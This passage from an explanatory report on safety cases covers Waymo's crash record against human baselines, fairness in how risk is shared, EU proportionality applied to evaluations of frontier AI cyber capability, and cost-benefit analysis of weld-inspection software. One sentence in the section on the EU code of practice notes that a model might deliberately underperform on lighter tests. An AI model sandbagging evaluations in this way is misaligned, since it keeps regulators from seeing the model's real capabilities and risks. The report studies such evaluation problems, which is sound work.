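About 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the main result would be a reduction of about 74 percent. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report all its own injury crashes, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit each city.

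The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the pattern independently with an earlier, smaller dataset. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After excluding incidents that a person would probably not have reported to the police, such as minor scrapes, researchers found 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Results for all reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

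Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than the human drivers around them. They provide little evidence about other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage. IIHS also thinks the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test its death rate separately. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have one death or none over that distance about 20 percent of the time, so a low count could easily be luck. The serious-injury figures are encouraging, but they do not rule out a rare fault that kills several people at once. The record also combines many software versions, and a new version could have a fault that the old ones did not.

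For these reasons, Waymo uses its internal safety process and a safety case, rather than the comparison, to decide whether its cars are safe enough to release. It uses the crash record afterwards as a check.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Waymo's lead on injury crashes is large enough to hold under most baselines. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90 percent fewer than for newer ones. The choice of baseline would matter much more for a fleet with a smaller lead. To show this, the table adds a hypothetical rival with 3 injury crashes per million miles. It assumes a rate of 2 for careful and competent drivers, since nobody has measured their rate.

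| Baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo (0.67) | Rival (3.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All human drivers in Waymo's areas | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 20% fewer |
| The same drivers, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% fewer | 17% more |
| Careful and competent drivers (assumed) | 2.0 | About two-thirds fewer | 50% more |
| Waymo's own cars | 0.67 | Same | 4.5 times as many |

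The rival would meet Germany's test and RAND's, but not Britain's. The result could also depend on the city. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. If the rival's rate were 3 in both places, it would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but less safe than those in Los Angeles.

Once a much safer system such as Waymo exists, being slightly safer than human drivers looks like a poor reason to approve a rival driverless system. European medical law reflects this when it refers to the state of the art. But if Waymo does not serve a town, rejecting the rival leaves people with human drivers, who are more dangerous on average. The most useful baseline is therefore whatever passengers would use instead.

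A Waymo trip may replace something other than a car trip. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if total driving rose by more than 80 percent, but its own figures do not support that threshold. If a Waymo trip replaces a human-driven one, passengers would have to travel about 5.6 times as far before injury crashes increased. If it replaces a train journey or a walk, any Waymo mile could add to the number of crashes. The effect on overall road safety, the British Act's other aim, depends on how many trips fall into each group.

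As with GAMAB, the baseline may itself be unsafe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare AI systems with people or older software that nobody formally certified. The same weakness can affect arguments about marginal risk, the risk a frontier AI model adds to what would exist without it.

### California's freeway ban

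On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

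Waymo's crash record covers only city streets, so the ban does not contradict it, but the ban illustrates why Khlaaf and Myers West reject the human average as a standard. *Goal-Based Regulation*, by a consultant at the British security firm NCC Group, cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman's argument that a car could be safer than human drivers overall and still make catastrophic mistakes that no competent driver would make. Driving into a closed lane where people are working on foot could be such a mistake.

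The California DMV called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" without saying how often human drivers enter construction zones. Its stronger argument was that the problem had come back. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar failures in April and May. The November incidents happened despite Waymo's corrections and an earlier restriction, according to the same report.

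The ban seems justified on that evidence. Waiting for injury statistics would mean waiting for construction workers to get hurt, and Waymo could still serve city streets under the ban. However, the ban may reduce safety, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Nobody can yet estimate that effect well, since Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. To have the ban lifted, the company must show that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Under the British draft, cars would be tested for the same behaviour before going into service.

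## Checking who gains and who bears the risk

Suppose a city replaces its human-driven cars with driverless ones, and yearly road deaths fall from 100 to 80. Deaths among people in cars fall from 80 to 50, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. (The figures are invented. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, according to the British consultation *Automated vehicles*.) The change is an improvement in total deaths and under GAMAB, which compares whole systems, but somebody who only walks is in more danger than before.

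*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that lower overall harm is necessary but not sufficient to make automated vehicles acceptable. It gives the example of a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that fleet, despite the lower death toll.

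### Finding the people who lose

Not all of the ten extra pedestrian deaths are among people who are worse off overall, because most pedestrians also travel by car. Suppose the city has a million residents who all walk the same distance, and 800,000 of them also use cars.

| Residents | Yearly risk of death before | Yearly risk after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
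| 800,000 who walk and use cars | 12 in 100,000 | 9.25 in 100,000 | 96 | 74 |
| 200,000 who only walk | 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 4 | 6 |

Eight of the ten extra pedestrian deaths are among car users, whose overall risk has fallen by almost a quarter. The other 200,000 residents face a risk 50 percent higher than before and get no safety benefit. Their risk, now 3 in 100,000, is still well below HSE's upper limit for the public, so checking it against that limit would not reveal the problem either.

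Crash records might not reveal it for a long time. By a rough calculation, the city would need about two years of records before the change and two after to have an even chance of distinguishing the fall in total deaths from ordinary variation. It would need about ten years of each to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 4 to 6 deaths among people who only walk. A small group can therefore bear a real increase in risk long after others have concluded from the total that the system is a success.

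A lower total number of deaths can also hide a feature that adds risk. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. Switching on the automated driver makes these cars more dangerous. They call this a "risk subsidy", because passengers bear an extra risk they could have avoided by driving themselves and keeping the automatic emergency braking.

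As Koopman and Widen summarise it, the European Commission expert report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) holds that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls, and that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. The invented fleet fails that test, although it would meet the British Act's aim of making roads safer overall. *Automated vehicles* reports that some respondents to the British government's earlier call for evidence thought the government's approach took too little account of the risks to vulnerable road users such as motorcyclists.

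### Maximising the total benefit

Someone who wants the greatest total benefit would approve the driverless cars, because 20 fewer people would die each year. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) explains why this reasoning is attractive when there are many similar risks. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, about 100 more people will actually die each year if belts are optional. The argument is weaker for rare accidents, because the actual number of deaths can differ greatly from the expected number.

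Hansson mainly objects that the calculation ignores who gets the benefits and who gets the harm. A polluting factory may bring Sweden economic benefits that outweigh the harm to health, while its neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the money. Adding everything up treats the neighbours' losses as if the rest of the country's gains made up for them.

Hansson also imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. A repairman can stop it but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman gives the best total outcome, with 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

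Many people would send him anyway, because ten deaths are expected if he doesn't go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a closer case, a choice between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of being killed and exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, and it seems harsh to put all the risk on one person to reduce expected deaths by 0.1. Much of the objection would disappear if that person volunteered, even though the expected deaths would be the same, so consent must matter too.

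### Rights and consent

People who only walk might say they have a right not to be killed by other people's cars. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether an action with even a slight probability of violating a right also violates it. If so, the city must ban driverless and human-driven cars alike, since both kill pedestrians. Allowing risks below some probability would avoid the ban, but Nozick pointed out that a tradition that treats stealing a penny as a violation of rights offers no basis for choosing the cut-off.

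Requiring everyone's actual consent leads to deadlock, because the 200,000 people who only walk could veto driverless cars and the 800,000 car users could veto keeping human drivers, who put them at greater risk.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Harsanyi assumed that they would suppose they had an equal chance of being anyone. They would then accept the driverless cars, because the average risk falls from 10 to 8 in 100,000. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position was least bad. If the worst-placed residents are those with the highest risk of death, they are the car users, so his rule also favours driverless cars. But if the worst-placed are the poorest, and many of them cannot afford to travel by car, the same rule could count against driverless cars. Rawls was choosing between whole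 social orders, so his rule is hard to apply to one fleet of cars. Hansson objects more generally that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would agree if they did not know their place in society.

### A fair share in a system of risks

Hansson starts from the view that everybody has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that other considerations can override this right. He looks for a rule for deciding when they do.

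Allowing any risk that is outweighed by its benefits would permit both the driverless cars and the polluting factory. Requiring that each exposed person gain more than they risk would protect people who only walk, but it would forbid almost all traffic, because a stranger's driving usually doesn't benefit the people it endangers. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, as when two drivers endanger each other but both gain from being allowed to drive. This justifies the driverless cars to their 800,000 users.

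People also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who never travels by car may buy goods from a factory whose fumes reach car users' homes. Hansson therefore considers whether a whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. That test alone would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

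Under this rule, the city has to justify exposing each person who only walks and show that the total risk is worth taking. The rule's weakness is that nobody tracks risks and benefits across a whole society, so a developer could claim that some unnamed benefit elsewhere makes up for almost any local unfairness. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail. His *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) gives a more practical method, in which analysts identify who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then look for ethically problematic combinations of these roles.

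### The York ethics argument

Researchers at the University of York built that check into PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance"), a template for assurance cases. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) defines a use of AI as ethically acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection alone does not make a system's use unacceptable, because the objection may be unreasonable.

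Their example is a driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main station to places within an area five miles wide. After describing the system, its purpose and its setting, the team writing the case would work through four arguments:

1. **Benefit.** Identify what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them, and monitor whether it lasts. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".
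2. **Harm.** Do the same for each group's risks, including anxiety, loss of privacy, discrimination and lost work as well as injury. Reduce them, and record what remains.
3. **Autonomy.** Check whether the system manipulates or deceives people, whether they can refuse it or stop it, and whether it responds to things they care about. A passenger alone at night, for example, may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
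4. **Justice.** Put the three records side by side, and argue that the distribution of benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy is equitable across everyone affected.

Transparency supports all four, because nobody can check the arguments without enough true, relevant and understandable information about the system and its developers' decisions.

"Equitable" here means fair in light of existing injustices and differences between groups. To support the justice claim, the team must first remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and those who bear risk for a minimal benefit must get more benefit or some compensation. Nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained. Porter and colleagues work on the assumption that deploying the system would be unacceptable if the team cannot meet these conditions. The team must then show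 that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and the people affected, or their representatives, try to agree on the remaining distribution of benefits and risks.

Habli and colleagues put this ethics argument at the top of their 2025 BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, the framework also includes SACE, a method for autonomous systems in complex environments, and AMLAS, a method for machine learning. Evidence that a model recognises pedestrians supports the claim that the taxi is safe, and that claim supports the ethics argument. Habli and colleagues deal with proportionality under justice, because whether a risk is acceptable often depends on weighing it against benefits. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its taxi rarely hits anyone and still fail to justify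 the service.

### One system, group by group

The table lists the benefits and risks in the taxi example, most of which come from Porter and colleagues. The last column applies their consent test to each group.

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Can they consent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Yes, if they know the risks and have another way to travel |
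| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets and cleaner air, if the service delivers them | Injury, stress, being filmed, poorer detection of people missing from the training data | Not individually, though a trustworthy regulator could consent for them |
| Human taxi drivers | None, unless somebody provides them | Lost work, injury on the road | No |
| Workers who build and run the service | Wages | Exploitation in the supply chain | Through their contracts, which means little if they have no other job |
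| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial and legal liability, damaged reputation | Yes |
| City council | Lower costs, more efficient transport | Blame and expense if the service fails | Yes, if it approves the service |

The taxi drivers bear risk without benefit, so the service is unacceptable until somebody compensates them, for example with retraining or other work. Pedestrians may need more than a slight improvement in safety. Porter and colleagues also point out possible inequalities, since the service might be inaccessible to disabled people, or residents on low incomes might have to go further to find affordable transport.

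This test is stricter than Hansson's because the benefit or compensation has to come with the system itself. That makes it better suited to a safety case, since a reviewer can check whether the taxi drivers got their retraining but not whether society as a whole treats them fairly.

The result still depends on how the team divides people into groups. In the invented city, 800,000 pedestrians gain from driverless cars and 200,000 lose. If the team treats pedestrians as a single group, it could easily conclude that they benefit overall. It would find the 200,000 only by separating them out, just as NHTSA's airbag figures looked much worse for children once analysts split the figures by seat.

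The team also has to decide whose risks and benefits to count. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include people who mine minerals for the system or label its training images, and future generations who will live with the environmental damage. Koopman and Widen raise a similar problem with deploying automated vehicles early, which can put today's road users at greater risk so that later ones benefit from what the developer learns.

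### When fairness costs lives

Improving the design is often the best way to fix an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose slowing the driverless cars near crossings reduced pedestrian deaths from 30 to 18 without changing deaths in cars. Total deaths would fall to 68 and everybody would be safer than under human drivers, though trips would take somewhat longer.

Now suppose the only remedy is to keep the cars off streets with many pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths stay at the original 20, but deaths in cars fall only to 65, because human drivers still make many of the journeys. The total is 85, five more than without the restriction, with seven more deaths among car users and two fewer among people who only walk.

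Someone could defend the restriction by comparing what each person stands to lose, but not by counting only total deaths. Without the restriction, each person who only walks faces an extra yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. With it, each car user forgoes a risk reduction of 0.875 in 100,000 but is still safer than before driverless cars arrived. The amounts at stake for each person are almost equal, so the decision depends largely on whether making someone worse off is more serious than giving someone else a smaller improvement.

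Compensating people who only walk might avoid the choice. At the pipeline operators' figure of £2.5 million per death, the extra risk to each of them is valued at £25 a year, or £5 million a year in total. Many people would find a £25 cheque insulting, and it would not help the two who die. Spending the £5 million on safer crossings would be better if it prevented those deaths. Accessible driverless cars might be better still for people who only walk because they are too old or disabled to drive, since these people could gain more from the new service than anyone else.

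### Safety against privacy and autonomy

Trade-offs can also arise when the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk. Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed at home. It has to monitor its user, who may be partly naked, and it can control the heating, curtains and lights. A support team can communicate with the user and check that the robot is working properly.

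Suppose the support team could also watch users by video all the time. For 10,000 users, this might prevent one more death from falls each year than an alarm worn on the wrist. Each user would have to accept being watched while undressed to reduce their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Some would agree and others would find it degrading. Letting users choose seems right, as with a medical treatment, provided they understand the choice and can refuse the video but still get the robot. But a user's agreement does not cover a visiting nurse or a spouse whom the camera also films.

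A designer might reduce the conflict by having the camera turn on only after the alarm detects a fall. Protecting privacy can also improve safety, because a user who hates being watched may unplug the robot and try to dress without help.

Habli and colleagues suggest deriving detailed rules for such cases from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. One rule might be to close the curtains before undressing the user, and another to obey the user's instructions about the curtains. These rules conflict if the user asks to keep the curtains open. Engineers can write the rules in a formal language and use software to find conflicts before the robot enters anyone's home. People still have to decide which rule takes priority.

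### When people still disagree

Porter and colleagues propose using reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls, to reach the final agreement on who gets which benefits and risks. Participants compare their intuitive judgements with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts, and adjust the proposal until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. In the taxi example, residents might agree if the council published air-quality measurements and promised to reconsider the service if the air became too dirty.

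This could work well when the parties want different things and a better design can satisfy them all. It is less promising when they disagree about what matters. In the invented city, an official who counts every death equally and a resident who only walks could know the same facts, examine their principles carefully, hold consistent views and still disagree about the restriction that leads to five deaths. Hansson, who values this kind of reasoning, warns that an equilibrium may never be reached because changes in the world keep creating new tensions.

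Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful participants could dominate the discussion. They recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on a result that participants could justify to everyone affected. But these safeguards do not determine what happens if the parties cannot agree. If disagreement stops the service from going ahead, every group has a veto, which is the problem that made actual consent unworkable. If somebody may dismiss an objection as unreasonable, that person decides the trade-off, and the method has not justified the decision.

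The participants also have few ways to measure what they are supposed to compare. Porter and colleagues call this the main practical limitation of PRAISE, and say that researchers have yet to work out how to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harm and constraints on autonomy. Researchers have begun to try the template on other systems, and *Ethics in conversation* (2023) tries it on AI voice agents for healthcare. But in 2025 Habli and colleagues still reported a "limited availability of practical methods" for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. A taxi company can count injuries before and after it launches a service, but it has no agreed way to show that the loss of privacy for people on the pavement is tolerable. The participants may then give injuries more weight just because injuries are easier to measure.

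## Deciding how much testing and analysis a risk deserves

A developer who knows how to measure a harm must still decide when to stop measuring. Tests cost money, take specialists' time, and can delay a system that would help people. But a developer who stops too early may release a system with a dangerous fault. Under the principle of proportionality of scrutiny, larger risks deserve more testing and analysis.

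ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors updated in October 2025, calls for more rigour when the hazard is more serious. This applies to the safety case as a whole, any cost-benefit analysis and the search for safer designs. For a novel or complex risk, good practice is usually only a starting point, and ONR expects analysis from first principles. Inspectors also limit their own work, checking a sample of each safety case and paying little attention to broadly acceptable risks.

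Matching the amount of testing to the size of a risk is harder for something new, because testing may be the only way to find out how large the risk is. An operator installing a familiar type of pump can start from decades of failure records, while the developer of a new AI model has much less evidence.

### The three-part test in EU law

In the European Union, a regulator that wants a company to do more testing has to respect a general legal principle that is also called proportionality. Lenaerts (2021), the president of the EU's Court of Justice, describes it as a limit on public authorities, which may not go further than their objectives require. A measure has to meet three conditions:

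- It must be suitable, which means that it actually helps to achieve a legitimate aim.
- It must be necessary, which means that nothing less burdensome would work equally well.
- It must be balanced, which means that its burden is not out of proportion to its benefit.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new AI model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers. A quiz about networking terms would be unsuitable because a model could get full marks and still be useless to a hacker. A month-long trial with professional hackers would be unnecessary if a week in a simulated network gave equally good evidence. Even the week-long test would be unbalanced if it cost millions and the model was obviously too weak to be dangerous.

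Lawyers describe the third condition in different ways. *Proportionality*, a glossary by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, requires the benefit to exceed the harm. Other lawyers require only that the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. If a test costs €100,000 and its results are worth €90,000, a regulator could demand it under the looser version but not the stricter one. In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about a ban on giving hormones to livestock, the Court of Justice said the disadvantages "must not be disproportionate to the aims pursued", which fits either version. In practice the court gives authorities wide discretion on complex questions, and it would have overturned the hormone ban only if the ban had been manifestly inappropriate.

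The EU proportionality principle protects companies from excessive demands by the state, whereas ALARP protects workers and the public from companies that do too little. A regulator could therefore satisfy the EU principle by requiring a modest test and still leave people exposed to a risk that a better test would have revealed.

### Applying the test to AI models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the three conditions to these evaluations. The article grew out of workshops at the European AI Office, which enforces these rules. Several of its authors work there but wrote in a personal capacity.

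They judge whether an evaluation is suitable by how much it reveals about the risk. A useful evaluation resembles real conditions, including incomplete information and human error. It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences in performance, so it can't be so easy that every model passes or so hard that every model fails. It measures an ability that matters for the harm in question and uses sound scientific methods.

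To decide whether an evaluation is necessary, the regulator compares its burden with that of other evaluations that are at least as informative. The burden includes developing and running the evaluation, and any intrusion into the company's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. The regulator rules out an evaluation if another provides at least as much information with less burden. The remaining evaluations form a frontier, along which a more informative evaluation is always more burdensome.

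The balancing step is to choose a point on that frontier. Mougan and colleagues would base this choice on how likely and how severe the harm is, how confident the assessors are in that estimate, and how heavy the burden is for the particular company. They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. Testing would continue until the assessors are confident enough. They give this confidence considerable weight because EU law also contains a precautionary principle.

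The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, uses a similar sequence. Developers run light, often automated tests at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training, and look more closely if the results are worrying. They must also complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

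Lighter tests can give false reassurance. A model might do poorly on one because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it deliberately performed below its ability. The code requires developers to guard against both problems in the full assessment, but not in the lighter tests. A company that uses a model internally for months before release could therefore rely on weak evidence during that time.

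### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate their method with a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

- **HonestCyberEval** shows the model the sections of code that contain deliberately inserted flaws. It is cheap and simple to run. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success says little about what the model could do in a real attack.
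- **BountyBench** is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so it can show where a model gets stuck. Testers have to set up and coordinate several systems, and each run costs more.
- **CyberGym** uses a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes the results statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive.

Each of the three tests can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide more cheaply, so all three are on the frontier. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and the other two only if there were signs of higher risk.

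The comparison quickly became outdated. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a success rate of 22 percent on CyberGym in 2025. In June 2026, four months after Mougan and colleagues published, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described the test as "essentially saturated", meaning the best models were already close to the highest achievable score. CyberGym, the most expensive of the three tests, may therefore no longer meet the sensitivity criterion for comparing the strongest models, though it can still separate weaker ones.

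Epoch AI also says that CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and requires it to write code that triggers a crash. In that form, the test measures the ability to exploit a known flaw more than the ability to discover an unknown one, and discovery was half of the original scenario. Running more CyberGym tasks would make the score more precise but would not make it a better measure of discovery.

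Saturation can also undermine a shortcut in the code of practice. A developer may do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed, for example by not giving outside evaluators free access to it after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the new model must score no higher on lightweight tests, apart from negligible differences. But two models of very different ability can get almost the same score on a saturated test. Epoch AI found this problem in early comparisons of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws. The code also requires developers to consider other evidence of increased risk, but a regulator would still need to check that the tests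 could detect a difference.

Testers can respond by adding harder stages. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on short challenges, which involve retrieving hidden "flags", and on long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three out of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it. Anthropic has since reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Claude Mythos 5.1. For models this capable, a regulator would learn little from starting with HonestCyberEval and could reasonably go straight to the harder tests.

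### What the method leaves to judgement

Mougan and colleagues do not say how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, leaving that to case-by-case decisions with scientific advice. The necessity step also involves judgement. One test may be more realistic and another more statistically reliable, so somebody has to decide whether the difference matters for the risk in question before calling them equally effective.

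The largest judgement is how much burden a given amount of information justifies. Mougan and colleagues say that this requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment" and that researchers still need to develop ways of measuring both the burden and the information. Their method can rule out a test that costs more and reveals less than another, but it can't show whether a regulator should make a company spend an extra €200,000 for somewhat more confidence that a model is safe.

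### Should software read the X-rays?

Analysts can put a price on information when they can estimate what a wrong decision would cost. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include HSE staff, does this for software that examines X-ray images of welds. An inspector may need several minutes for each image and can get tired, while the software works almost instantly. But if either misses a defect, a pressure vessel could leak or burst.

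Di Francesco and colleagues define the risk of using a model as its expected cost. With a fixed list of possible weld conditions and model outputs, the formula is

risk = sum of (probability of the condition × probability of the output in that condition × cost of the combination).

For a cracked weld, for example, the analyst multiplies the chance of each possible output from the software by the cost of what follows, then adds the results. The cost is that of the resulting failure if the software calls the weld sound, and that of the repair if it finds the crack. Benefits count as negative costs.

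The researchers tested the software on 246 images, and it classified 231 correctly. It called nine defective welds sound, two with cracks and seven with porosity (small holes left by gas). It also called five sound welds defective and mistook one defect for another type. It correctly identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration, in which the weld metal does not reach the full depth of the joint.

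Di Francesco and colleagues compare an inspector who reads every image, software that decides alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the images that the software classifies as showing cracking or lack of penetration. In their example, an inspector costs £350 per image, and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. A failure caused by lack of penetration costs £97,500 on average. A failure caused by cracking costs half as much, and one caused by porosity costs a tenth as much.

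| Actual condition of the weld | Inspector | Software alone | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect. But the operator must choose a method before knowing which welds are defective, so the best choice depends on the proportion that are sound. Compared with the inspector, the hybrid saves about £306 on each sound weld and costs an average of £1,666 more on each defective one, if the three defects are equally common. The hybrid is therefore cheaper than the inspector overall when more than about 84.5 percent of welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4 percent if all the defects are porosity and 87.2 percent if they are all cracks.

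### When another test is worth buying

The value of information is the expected loss from the best decision available now, minus the expected loss from the best decision after further testing. If no possible test result would change the decision, the test has no value in this sense. Analysts often calculate the value of perfect information, which would remove all doubt about the software's error rates, because no real test can be worth more.

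For 100 images that show lack of penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues put this ceiling at £5,107. Further testing is worth most for this defect even though the software identified it correctly all 60 times, because those results do not rule out future mistakes. The analysis starts by assuming that all error rates are equally plausible, so after 60 successes there is still a 1 in 64 chance that the software will call such a weld sound. At £97,500 per failure, that chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld, which is more than the difference between the software and the inspector.

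The software would become cheaper than the inspector for these welds if it classified about 270 images of them without a mistake, instead of 60. If each of the 210 additional images cost £350 to obtain and check, the test would cost about £74,000, far above the ceiling for 100 welds. For a company with 2,000 such welds, the ceiling would be about £102,000, and the test might be worth buying. How much testing makes sense therefore depends partly on how many decisions will rely on the result.

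The software performed worst on porosity, classifying 7 of 45 porous welds as sound. Further testing on porosity would be worth less, however, because the error rate is so high that more results would be very unlikely to make the software look better than the inspector. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that testing should go where it can improve decisions, which is not always where uncertainty is greatest.

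The £5,107 applies only to welds that have this defect, so it is not a budget for a real project. If 1 weld in 100 lacks penetration, an operator would have to inspect 10,000 welds to find 100 with the defect. Further tests would be valuable only if they could change which method is best for the whole project, so the full calculation has to weight each defect by how common it is.

### What minimising expected cost leaves out

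Di Francesco and colleagues treat the risk from using the software as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. They give a pound of harm the same weight as a pound of savings, whereas HSE's test applies a disproportion factor.

Giving more weight to harm makes the hybrid harder to justify. If its extra loss on defective welds counts three times, the share of sound welds needed to justify it rises from 84.5 to about 94 percent. If the loss counts ten times, the share rises to about 98 percent. Suppose 950 of 1,000 welds are sound. The hybrid saves about £291,000 on those welds, adds £83,000 in costs on the other 50 and leaves about four defective welds unrepaired. The savings are 3.5 times the extra loss, so an operator could justify the hybrid if the loss counts three times but not if it counts ten times.

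In a British safety case, a lower expected cost would not be enough to justify switching to the hybrid where inspectors already read the images. HSE requires a replacement for good practice to be at least as effective, and the hybrid fails this condition because it misses defects that the inspector would find.

The thresholds also depend on the assumed cost of a failure. In the example, a major failure such as a rupture costs £240,000 on average, about a tenth of the value that UKOPA places on preventing one death. That figure is plausible only if ruptures rarely kill anyone. But the calculation also treats every unrepaired defect as if it led to a failure, which probably overstates the harm. Di Francesco and colleagues present the costs as inputs that others can replace, and an operator would need to do so before relying on the thresholds.

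### The inspector who never makes a mistake

The comparison also assumes that the inspector is always right. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic and say they chose it to compare the software with the best possible inspector. The assumption is cautious when comparing the software with an inspector, but it hides a weakness of the hybrid.

Suppose the inspector overlooks 2 percent of each type of defect and makes no other mistakes. Using the software alone would then be cheaper than using the inspector if more than about 66 percent of welds were sound, down from 85 percent with a perfect inspector. The threshold for the hybrid would fall only slightly, to about 84 percent, because the hybrid relies on the same inspector to confirm the most serious defects. If 90 percent of welds were sound, the inspector's errors would make the software alone the cheapest method instead of the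 hybrid.

The hybrid never finds a defect that the software has missed, because the inspector sees only the images that the software flags. The only benefit of the human check is that it prevents unnecessary repairs, and a fallible inspector will also dismiss some real defects that the software found. A safety case that relies on human review of an AI system should therefore specify which outputs people see. If the aim is to catch missed defects, the software could instead check the images that an inspector has already passed. This would cost more than the hybrid, but the inspector and the software could then catch each other's mistakes.

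An operator should also measure how often its own inspectors are wrong. Testing them on a few hundred images with known defects might help the operator choose between inspectors and software more than another large test of the software alone.

### Should a poorer company do less testing?

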